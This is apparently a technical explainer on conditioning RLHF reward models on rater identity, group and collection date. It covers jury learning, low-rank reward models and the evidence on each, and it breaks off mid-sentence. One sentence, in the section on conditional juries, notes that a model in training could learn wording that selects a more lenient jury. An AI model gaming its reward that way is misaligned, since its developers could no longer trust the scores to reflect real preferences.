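# Reward models conditioned on rater and collection date as remedies for changing preference labels

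## Why preference labels change and what a standard reward model assumes

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's judgements, called labels, and then use its scores to train or steer a language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Over the months or years in which the labels are collected, some of the people who supply them, called raters here, leave and others join, and those who stay may come to prefer different things. A standard reward model takes in only the prompt and the response, so training mixes all the raters' labels together. One proposed remedy, conditioning, gives the model an extra input, such as the rater, the rater's demographic group or the date of collection, so that its score can depend on who judged and when.

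### From comparisons to a score

Most preference data consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual process. The developer and a data vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. Raters then compare responses from a recent version of the model in training, often on a graded scale, and the vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical contract. Before training, developers generally reduce each graded answer to a binary label, with one response chosen and the other rejected. A wave is a round of collection with its own date and pool of raters.

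To turn comparisons into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward that the model gives to response y on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of preferring one response to another equal to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

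Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this model as the basis of the most common reward-model objective.

Training picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. For n labels, that means minimising the loss

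L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ))

which is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Each term holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and nothing else. Shuffle the raters' names and the dates across the whole dataset, and the loss stays exactly the same. A model trained this way on all labels together is a pooled reward model.

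When many raters compare the same two responses and a fraction p choose y₁, their average contribution to the loss is −[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))], where Δ is the reward difference. This is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, so if 70% choose y₁, the best-fitting Δ is about 0.85. The result is the same whether seven of ten raters always choose y₁ and the other three never do, or all ten choose it 70% of the time.

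A standard reward model assumes that all raters share one latent preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The model therefore treats a rater's departure from the shared score as random error. This does little harm when the departures are independent and centred on a common preference, because they average out as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a persistent bias in one direction does not average out, and this holds even if the raters never influence one another.

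A common amendment keeps the single reward function but gives each rater a reliability β, so the probability becomes σ(βΔ). Liu and colleagues find this restrictive because one number has to describe a rater on every kind of prompt. A low positive β moves a rater's choices closer to chance without changing which response the rater is more likely to prefer, and a negative β reverses the rater's preferences on every prompt. Neither can represent someone who likes caution in medical answers and bluntness in essay feedback.

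### Split votes and unanimous votes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested how pooled reward models handle comparisons on which raters disagree. They used MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair), which both kept individual raters' labels. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Few of these disagreements looked like mistakes. In a hand-coded sample, verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

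The team then trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset and tested whether a small reward difference identified the disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn disputed pair has a smaller difference than a randomly drawn undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Models trained on the majority label scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, while models trained on every rater's label separately scored 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger outside reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. All of these scores are below 0.5, so a small reward difference did not distinguish split votes from unanimous ones in any of the models.

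The result is almost inevitable for the majority-label models, since a majority vote gives a 3–1 split and a 4–0 vote the same label. It is more informative for the models trained on every label. The calculation above shows that a split should pull the reward difference towards zero when one pair has many labels, but a real model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people, and these models could not. Even with a perfect fit, a difference near zero would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that people are split into two opposing groups.

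Zhang and colleagues' remedy was a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It raised the AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582 with no loss of accuracy on the preferred response, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea further. The variance measures how much raters disagree, but it does not show which raters hold which view or whether their views have changed since the last wave. A developer cannot work that out afterwards from the comparisons alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, pairwise labels do not identify the distribution of preferences behind them without some further record.

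### Two waves with the same pooled labels

Suppose users ask a chatbot about mixing a painkiller with alcohol, and raters choose between a cautious answer and a blunt one. Group A prefers the cautious answer 80% of the time, and group B prefers it 40% of the time. In the first wave of labeling, group A supplies 75% of the labels and group B 25%, so the pooled rate for the cautious answer is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. In the second wave, the pooled rate is 50%, a drop that at least two different changes could explain.

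| | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Share of labels | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 80% | 40% | 75% A, 25% B | 70% |
| Wave 2, different pool | 80% | 40% | 25% A, 75% B | 50% |
| Wave 2, same pool, changed views | 60% | 20% | 75% A, 25% B | 50% |

If the vendor has recruited more of group B, the drop is a population change, meaning that average labels changed because different people are labelling, though no individual has changed. If the same people came back in the same proportions and each group now chooses the cautious answer 20 points less often, the drop is a value change, a lasting change in what the same individuals prefer. The pooled labels are identical in both cases, so a pooled reward model trained on two equal-sized waves predicts 60% either way, which is too low for the first wave and too high for the second.

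The developer should respond differently to the two changes. After a population change, no label is out of date, but the developer has to decide how much each group should count. Giving group A 75% of the weight again would return the second wave's rate for the cautious answer to 70%. After a value change, the same reweighting does nothing because group A already has that share. The raters no longer hold the preferences recorded in the first wave, so the developer has reason to collect new labels or give old ones less weight. A developer who mistakes a population change for a value change throws away good labels and adopts whatever mix of people the vendor happened to hire. A developer who makes the opposite mistake keeps training towards a 70% rate for the cautious answer when neither group now chooses it more than 60% of the time.

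The word "lasting" in the definition matters because some raters have no settled view that could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who picks the cautious answer in March and the blunt one in June may have changed values, or may have had no settled view either time.

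### How much real waves differ

Changing the pool of raters can change labels even when the comparisons stay the same. Each pair in the MultiPref dataset has two labels from ordinary crowd workers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and found that the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Part of that is probably variation between individuals rather than between crowd workers and experts, because each pool had only two people per pair, and the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs in the whole dataset.

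A rater pool can also shift without anyone joining or leaving, because its makeup depends on each group's share of the labels. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core team of about 30 raters, roughly half from the freelance site Upwork and half from Amazon's crowd-work platform, Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk raters usually produced 80–85% of a week's comparisons, partly because they were paid per task. A new pay scheme could therefore have changed the pooled preference rate even if no rater's preferences changed.

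Instructions, prompts and the models that wrote the responses may also differ between waves. The raters' condition may differ too. For example, in a set of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a single session.

These causes tend to occur together. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches and added raters as it went. The share of labels reading "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches. Meta attributes this to improving models, which gave raters two good answers to choose between. That is plausible, but new raters were joining over the same weeks, and labels pooled across all raters cannot rule out that the newcomers were more hesitant.

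In a later Meta project, this made a reward model less accurate on later batches of data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained Bradley-Terry models for the company's chat characters on successive batches from September to December 2024. The model trained on data up to 23 September matched the raters' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch of fixed conversations, but only 56–58% from the three later batches. For raters' live conversations with the characters, its accuracy on later batches was 50–51%, no better than guessing.

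Retraining on all data up to December raised accuracy on the December batch of fixed conversations to 74.2% without lowering accuracy on the September batch. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping their guidelines nearly constant. The result is also evidence against a large change in raters' values. If raters had reversed their preferences on similar comparisons, training on the pooled data should have improved accuracy on December and reduced it on September. The evidence is not conclusive, because the later conversations came from newer chat models, and their style could have let the reward model fit each batch separately.

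### Rater, group and date as inputs

Conditioning replaces r(x, y) with a reward that also depends on the rater, the rater's group, the date, or some combination of these. The extra input has to change the difference between the rewards of the two responses being compared. If it only adds a fixed amount to both rewards, for a generous rater or a month when raters were lenient, that amount cancels and the model makes the same predictions as one that pools all the labels.

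Some of the three inputs are harder to obtain than others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, while rater identifiers are less dependable. Jha found that HelpSteer2 includes only averaged scores and no rater identities, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to obtain and release the individual labels themselves. A developer may therefore condition on the date because it is the only input left in the dataset, whether or not it is the useful one.

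An input's usefulness depends on whether it lets a model distinguish the two second waves in the table, which have the same pooled labels, and on what difficulties it creates once the system is in use. Most deployment users (the people who use the finished system) never labelled any training data. A reward that depends on the rater still needs some rater's preferences to score responses to these users, so somebody has to choose whose preferences to use.

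## How jury learning models each rater and selects who votes

Jury learning requires the developer to specify openly what kinds of people should decide how a text is judged. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new piece of text. The system forms a jury of modelled raters who fit the developer's specification and combines their predicted scores into one decision. The team built it to judge whether social media comments are toxic, but a reward model could use the same design with a different loss.

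### From a comment to a verdict

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had already collected the data for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). They recruited 17,280 raters in the United States through Mechanical Turk and obtained five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each rater scored at least 20 comments (about 31 on average) from 0, not at all toxic, to 4, extremely toxic, and answered questions on topics including race, gender, age, politics and education. The researchers deliberately weighted the sample towards comments that divide people.

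Gordon and colleagues treated the problem much like film recommendation, with raters in place of viewers and comments in place of films. A film service can usually use other viewers' ratings of a film, but a moderation system has to rely on a comment's text because nobody has rated the comment yet.

To predict one rater's score for one comment, the model uses several embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it adjusts during training. The text's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model for English tweets. The rater's embedding, called the rater vector, has 32 numbers and starts out random. Each of the rater's groups also has an embedding, shared by everyone in that group. The model can learn little about a person from twenty labels, so it uses the group embeddings to represent what the rater has in common with other members and the rater vector to represent how this rater differs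 from them.

The model concatenates the embeddings and passes them to a Deep & Cross Network, a design from online recommendation systems. Its cross layers multiply features, so a rater's identity can matter more for some comments than for others. Ordinary dense layers learn further patterns, and the network outputs a single predicted score. The team trained the whole model for two passes through the data, then froze BERTweet, because models of its kind soon overfit, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

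The developer then specifies what kind of rater should fill each of the jury's seats (usually twelve), for example six women and six men, or three Black liberals. The system draws matching raters at random from the dataset, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this with new draws (100 times in the team's study) and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. A verdict of 1 or more means toxic. Using the median limits the effect of a few raters whose scores the model predicts badly, but not of an error that affects most raters. The spread of the averages shows how much the verdict depends on which raters were drawn.

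### Replacing scores with comparisons

Training minimises the squared error between actual and predicted scores. If rater iₖ gave comment xₖ the score sₖ, and f is the model's prediction, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ − f(xₖ, iₖ))²

A reward model learns from comparisons, so it needs the Bradley-Terry loss instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) writes rᵢ(x, y) for the reward that rater i implicitly assigns to response y on prompt x. The same network could compute this reward from the text, rater and group embeddings, and training would minimise

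L = −(1/n) Σₖ log σ(r_iₖ(xₖ, chosenₖ) − r_iₖ(xₖ, rejectedₖ))

This loss is the same as the pooled model's, except that each reward also depends on the rater, so shuffling the raters' names across comparisons changes it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes reward models fit this way to comparisons labeled with the rater's identity.

The voting also has to change when jurors compare responses instead of scoring them. A toxicity score of 1 means "slightly toxic" for every juror, so it makes sense to average the scores and apply a cut-off. Rewards learned from comparisons have no common zero across jurors, so a pairwise jury should compare two responses at a time and either average the jurors' predicted probabilities or count their votes.

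Comparisons also hide how harsh each rater is in general. Some people score everything as more toxic than others do, and this matters a great deal in the toxicity data. Kumar and colleagues applied a personal cut-off for each rater to an existing toxicity classifier, Google Jigsaw's Perspective. This raised accuracy by 86% on average, while a cut-off for each demographic group raised it by 22%. A rater's general harshness cancels out in a comparison, so a reward model would miss some of what a toxicity model gains from knowing the rater, though we can't tell how much from toxicity scores alone.

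### What the rater's identity adds

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual scores on the 0–4 scale. A version of BERTweet given only the text had an error of 0.90. With the raters' groups as an input, the error was 0.81, and with both their groups and their identities, it was 0.61.

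The rater's identity therefore accounts for 0.20 of the total improvement of 0.29. This comparison is also cleaner because the team removed only the rater's identity from the network, whereas the text-only model also had a simpler design. On this task, two people of the same race, gender and politics still differ a lot in what they find toxic. If a vendor replaced its raters with others from the same groups, a model given only the groups would miss much of the resulting change in labels.

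The text-only model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, a gap of 35%. The full model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65, a gap of about 5%.

To test whole juries, the team used 550 comments that ten people had rated and compared the average of the ten real scores with the average of the ten predictions. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the text-only model. The error fell because the average of ten people still depends heavily on who they are. Individual differences largely average out in a big enough panel, so this result does not show that the model is better at estimating what the whole population thinks.

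All these results are for raters who also had ratings in the training data. Each rater had given at least 20 ratings, and only about two of them were in the test set, so most were available for training. Someone who never labelled anything has no rater vector, so the error of 0.61 does not apply to them.

### The moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 people who moderate online communities, mostly on Discord, to design a jury for a fictional platform. Each moderator read sample comments and filled twelve seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The analysis excluded two juries whose moderators used "Other" to mean "anyone", leaving 16. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high on the juries as among the dataset's raters, who were 74% White, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen of the 16 moderators wrote that they wanted diversity,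 fairness or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the text-only model's decisions. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury, because the juries also used a different model from the one whose decisions they reversed. Some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's own proportions, which would have been a better comparison. The figure does show that the moderators wanted a very different mix of people from the dataset's default, but not that the new decisions were better.

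### Conditional and counterfactual juries

In a conditional jury, some seats depend on what the comment is about. Gordon and colleagues give an example with six permanent seats and six that go to women if a tweet contains #metoo, or to Black jurors if it contains #blm. A topic model, rather than keywords, could also determine who fills the conditional seats.

A reward model could likewise choose its jury based on the prompt, with more medically trained raters for questions about drugs. The jury's composition should depend only on the prompt. If it also depended on the response, different juries could score two answers to the same question, and a language model in training might learn to use wording that selects the more lenient jury.

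A counterfactual jury is the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose group k has pₖ of the twelve seats and a predicted score of sₖ, so the jury's average is v = Σₖ pₖsₖ / 12. If v is 1 or less, the jury has found the comment non-toxic. The system then searches for a new allocation p* that solves

minimise Σₖ (pₖ − p*ₖ)², subject to Σₖ p*ₖ = 12, every p*ₖ a whole number of at least 0, and Σₖ p*ₖsₖ / 12 > 1

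Standard optimisation software can solve this. The same idea works for preferences. In the earlier example about painkillers and alcohol, group A prefers the cautious answer 80% of the time and group B 40%. A jury with nine seats for A and three for B has an average preference of 70% for caution. Giving A three seats and B nine produces a tie, so the blunt answer wins only when A has two seats or fewer. Reversing the verdict would therefore mean moving seven of the twelve seats from A to B, and a developer could reasonably conclude that the verdict doesn't depend on the exact mix. If moving one seat were enough, the developer would need a much stronger justification for the choice of jury.

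### Later tests

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) reused the toxicity ratings in *When the Majority is Wrong* and confirmed that information about the rater helps. They described each rater to a language model in plain English. Their copy of the data had no rater identifiers, so they assigned one to each distinct set of survey and demographic answers. Adding these identifiers to the text raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92, while adding demographic details and answers about online habits and opinions, without identifiers, lowered it to 0.69. They suspect that language models make poor use of arbitrary labels.

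Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, came closer to the original design by learning a vector for each rater, starting from random values. The vectors barely reduced the error, which was about 0.80, against 0.81 for a model with the same background information but no vectors. The researchers matched the original design's error of 0.61 by instead using an off-the-shelf embedding model to encode a description of each rater's demographics, survey answers and past ratings.

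| Information about the rater | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues | Jaggi and colleagues, best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Groups | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Groups and identity | 0.61 | 0.85 | – |
| Groups and survey answers | – | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Groups, survey answers and past ratings | – | – | 0.61 |

The top row suggests that part of the original improvement came from a weak baseline. With newer text embeddings, the text-only error was 0.75, and adding everything known about the rater reduced it by 0.14, about half the original reduction of 0.29. The comparison is rough because the studies may not have used the same test comments. A rater's judgments of earlier comments are clearly informative, but a learned rater vector is only one way to use them, and apparently a hard one to get right.

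Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer text model and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity ratings, the data on which it had first succeeded. Rater overlap between the training and test sets was only 40% for that dataset, compared with 85–92% for the others. This is a plausible cause, since learned rater vectors don't help with raters who weren't in the training data. It can't be the whole explanation, because the team's own model also used rater vectors and ranked first on the same split.

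*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) later used a jury much as one would use a reward model, to choose between AI-written texts. The texts were for Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes. The system then drew past raters at random, predicted how each would rate every candidate, and combined the predictions with a formula that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It kept the highest-scoring note that passed checks for neutrality and valid links.

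Twenty newly recruited participants preferred that note to a randomly selected candidate 61.5% of the time. The advantage is modest, but it is the most relevant evidence here for reward models because these participants were not the modelled jurors. It suggests that a jury of known raters can help pick text that other people like.

### Who chooses the jury

None of these results can justify a particular jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They defend jury learning as a fair procedure rather than a guarantee of fair outcomes. They argue that an organisation should publish its jury's composition and let the people affected contest it, somewhat as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes a juror on improper grounds. They also suggest a public version of the tool in which anyone could try a different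 jury. These proposals are sensible, but the software does not enforce them.

Fleisig and colleagues object that the person choosing jurors may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may pick jurors who confirm what that person already thinks. Their own system predicts the targeted group from the text and then predicts how members of that group would rate it. This moves the choice from the moderator to the designers, who have decided in advance that the targeted group's view deserves special attention. They argue that its members bear the harm and know most about it.

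The lack of a standard for fairness extends beyond juries. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveyed more than 110 works on disagreement between raters and concluded that most fairness tests report gaps between groups without specifying what would count as fair. For example, the smaller gap between Asian and Black raters means that the model predicts both groups about equally well, but it doesn't show how many jury seats either group should have.

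Small groups pose a more practical problem. Each characteristic that a developer adds to a seat leaves fewer raters to fill it. The test set included 424 Hispanic raters, but only 54 Hispanic conservative men. The interface rejects a group with too few raters and prompts the developer to collect more data. In the moderator study, the team had to drop an average of 4% of the requested seats for this reason. Even a group that passes this check may be too small to model well. When data is scarce, the model draws on raters who seem similar, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this could erase a small group's distinctive views. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for such groups may reflect stereotypes. To reduce these risks, Gordon and colleagues model individuals, show how widely a group's members differ, and check the errors for every group separately, although the error check is unreliable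 for groups with only a few dozen members.

### Resetting a jury as preferences change

Gordon and colleagues propose jury learning partly so that developers can change whose views a classifier reflects as "tasks change or culture shifts". Developers can change the jury's composition without new labels or retraining. This works well when the rater population changes. In the painkiller example, a jury with nine seats for A and three for B would stay at 70% for the cautious answer whatever mix of raters the vendor hired, as long as the model had learned both groups well.

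A change in the raters' own values is different, because the model represents each juror as they were when they labelled. Kumar and colleagues surveyed people in a single sitting, with a median length of 13 minutes, about comments from December 2019 to August 2020. A jury drawn from those raters can give a verdict on a comment posted today, but the verdict estimates what they would have thought when surveyed, because the data doesn't show how they have changed since. If they had been surveyed again later, one fixed vector per rater would have blended their old and new views.

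Changing the jury's composition can even hide the problem. Suppose that both groups now choose the cautious answer 20 points less often, so the true rate is 50%, but the model has only the first wave of labels. A jury with nine seats for A and three for B still predicts 70%. A developer who noticed the discrepancy could give A three seats and B nine, which would lower the prediction to 50%, but the model would still be using each group's old preferences. The new jury would also shift the verdict on every other question that divides A from B, even where nobody has changed their mind. No composition could lower the prediction below 40%, the rate at which group B used to choose the cautious answer.

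Only new labels can update the jurors themselves. De and colleagues describe each rater with two numbers, calculated from all the ratings available up to the end of a given period. A juror can therefore change as the real person keeps rating, although old ratings still count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes renewing the jury with new raters.

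## Reward models that describe each rater with a few numbers

Jury learning represents each rater with 32 numbers, which a large network combines with the text in ways that are hard to trace. A low-rank reward model takes a much simpler approach, learning a few reward functions from all raters' labels and describing each rater by how much weight they give each function. This helps most with new raters, because a few comparisons may be enough to estimate so few weights.

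### Shared functions and personal weights

Let V₁, …, V_K be K reward functions that all raters share, each of which scores a response y to a prompt x. Rater n has a rater vector w_n made up of K weights, and the personal reward is the product of the two:

r_n(x, y) = w_n · V(x, y) = w_n1 V₁(x, y) + … + w_nK V_K(x, y)

The painkiller question can be modelled with one function that rewards caution and another that rewards directness. Suppose the cautious answer scores 2 for caution and 0 for directness, and the blunt answer scores 0 for caution and 2 for directness. For a rater with weights (0.85, 0.15), the cautious answer's reward is higher by 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.4, so the Bradley-Terry model gives an 80% chance that the rater chooses it. For a rater with weights (0.4, 0.6), the difference is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. These are the rates of groups A and B in the earlier example, so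 one model can represent two raters who rank the answers in opposite orders.

Nobody has to name the functions in advance. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the functions and the rater vectors together, by making everyone's observed choices as probable as possible. If D_n is the set of comparisons from rater n, the joint likelihood is

L(V, w₁, …, w_N) = Πₙ Π₍ₓ, chosen, rejected₎ ∈ Dₙ σ(w_n · [V(x, chosen) − V(x, rejected)])

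Every comparison helps to determine V, but only rater n's own comparisons directly determine w_n. Bose and colleagues average the logarithm of this likelihood within each rater before maximising it, so a person who labels ten times as much doesn't have ten times the influence on V. This reduces the effect of one kind of population change, in which a new pay scheme alters how many labels each rater supplies.

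The name "low-rank" comes from matrix algebra. A table with a row for each rater and a column for each possible response would be too large to fill in. But if K numbers describe each row and K describe each column, a small sample of comparisons can determine the rest of the table. Recommendation systems have long relied on this assumption.

Once the developer fixes V, a new rater adds only K unknowns, the weights w. For any pair of responses, the difference z = V(x, y₁) − V(x, y₂) is a list of K known numbers, and the rater chooses y₁ with probability σ(w · z). Liu and colleagues note that fitting a linear reward of this kind is logistic regression on feature differences, which standard software solves reliably. In the LoRe experiments, each shared function is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes from the prompt and response. With K = 10, the developer estimates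 10 numbers for a new rater, instead of the 4,096 needed for a separate linear reward model.

A rater's vector has meaning only relative to V. If the model puts no constraint on the weights, doubling V₁ and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every reward unchanged. A developer who relearns V after each wave therefore can't treat a change in someone's vector as a change in that person's values. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this problem by keeping the original V and fitting only new vectors to later waves.

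### How much the weights improve predictions

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. In each, they learned V from half the raters, then fitted a vector for each of the other raters from a few comparisons and predicted that rater's remaining choices. PersonalLLM's raters are simulated, and their tastes are random mixtures of ten existing reward models. TL;DR contains crowd workers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and the team used data from 40 of those workers. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models in live conversations.

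The baseline was a pooled Bradley-Terry model that used the same 4,096 numbers. LoRe outperformed it in every test. The gain on PRISM was ten percentage points, even though each new rater in that dataset had supplied fewer than four comparisons on average.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce most of this advantage. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, they ran LoRe and a pooled model on the same three datasets, with a small language model that they trained in full.

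| Accuracy for new raters | Pooled, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Pooled, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% |

The PRISM results are the hardest to reconcile. The two pooled models were about equally accurate, and the new raters in the later study had supplied more than nine comparisons each, which should have helped LoRe. The base models differed, the teams may have built their comparisons from the ratings differently, and each team had its own method to promote. Until someone finds the cause, a developer shouldn't count on a ten-point gain from real raters. The gain on PersonalLLM in the first study is less surprising, since its simulated raters' rewards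 are weighted sums of ten shared functions.

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed nearly the same model in 2025 under the name reward factorization. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, they found that ten comparisons were enough to infer a new person's weights. Their method starts training from a matrix decomposition of the labels, which makes training more stable, and chooses informative questions for each new person. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the most diverse PersonalLLM raters, the method scored 94.4% for raters in the training data, against 90.3% for the pooled model, but 81.1% for new raters, against 90.5%. Each new rater's nine comparisons came from the existing dataset instead of being chosen for that rater, which may explain part of the shortfall.

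In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same design and measured how many comparisons a new person must supply. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Sixty of these raters labelled the prompts and responses of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 comparisons. The team then used 32 learned functions to predict the choices of 500 new simulated users.

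| Comparisons from each new user | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with personal weights | 54.8% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

A pooled model scored 62.6% without any comparisons from the user, so personal weights based on five or fewer comparisons made predictions worse. The exact threshold depends on the simulation, but the problem is general because many different sets of weights can explain five choices, and most of them predict the sixth badly.

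Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the 1,024 features learned by the pooled model, which was trained without rater identities. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as with no personal weights, while the functions learned with identities gave 70.5% from the same ten comparisons. A developer who discards rater identities during training may therefore be unable to recover the benefit by asking each user a few questions later.

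The same paper derives a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can differ from its loss across the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the main term is

√(2g(A/n + B)/m)

where A measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, B measures how much the average loss varies between raters, and g depends on the confidence level. If A and B are equal, going from 10 to 20 comparisons per rater shrinks this term by about 2%, whereas doubling the number of raters shrinks it by 29%. For a fixed labelling budget, the bound favours many raters with few comparisons each. A vendor can't take this to its limit, since a single comparison says very little about a rater's weights.

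The team used simulated people in these experiments to control how much raters disagreed. In a test closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, holding out one at a time as the new user. Personal weights matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the team had first kept only comparisons on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the result measures the method's gain on contested questions and overstates its value on an ordinary mix.

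### Preferences outside the shared functions

A low-rank model can represent only preferences that its shared functions, or features, can express. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robotics paper, describes a finite set of features as a truncation of the infinite set needed to express every possible reward.

Suppose a new rater cares about humour, but the model has functions only for caution and directness. If two answers differ only in how funny they are, both functions score them equally, so w · z = 0 and the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers either one. This is true whatever the weights, so more comparisons from that rater don't help. If the funnier answers in the comparisons also happen to be more direct, the model can give the rater a high weight on directness and then recommend blunt answers without the jokes the rater wants.

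Constraints on the weights further narrow the range of preferences the model can represent. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. It therefore can't represent a rater who dislikes something everyone else likes, such as long answers, unless the model happens to learn a separate function that favors short answers. Barreto and colleagues allow any weights, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* drops LoRe's constraint for this reason.

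A larger K makes the set of functions richer, but it also means estimating more weights for each new rater. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many functions, the model may in effect become a separate reward model for each training rater and learn little that carries over to others. Bose and colleagues choose K by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data. This can find the best K for the disagreements already in the labels, but not for concerns that no rater had yet expressed. If raters start to care about something new between waves, the developer has to relearn V as well as the weights.

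### A distribution instead of a single vector

The models described so far give a single best estimate of each rater's vector, however few comparisons the rater has made. A variational model instead estimates a probability distribution over the vector, which should be wider for a rater with three comparisons than for one with three hundred.

Poddar and colleagues introduced this approach to reward modelling in 2024 with variational preference learning. An encoder network reads a rater's past comparisons and outputs a distribution over a latent vector, which the reward model takes as an input alongside the response. The encoder can process a new rater's comparisons without further training. But Barreto and colleagues point out that the original tests on UltraFeedback used the same four simulated raters for training and evaluation, so they didn't measure accuracy for new people. When Bose and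 colleagues tested the method on new people in PRISM, it scored 58.2%, below the pooled model's 61.0%, and extra comparisons barely improved it.

Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization combines an encoder with shared functions. The encoder turns each of a rater's comparisons into a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², for each dimension of a preference space. The model then multiplies the curves together, which gives

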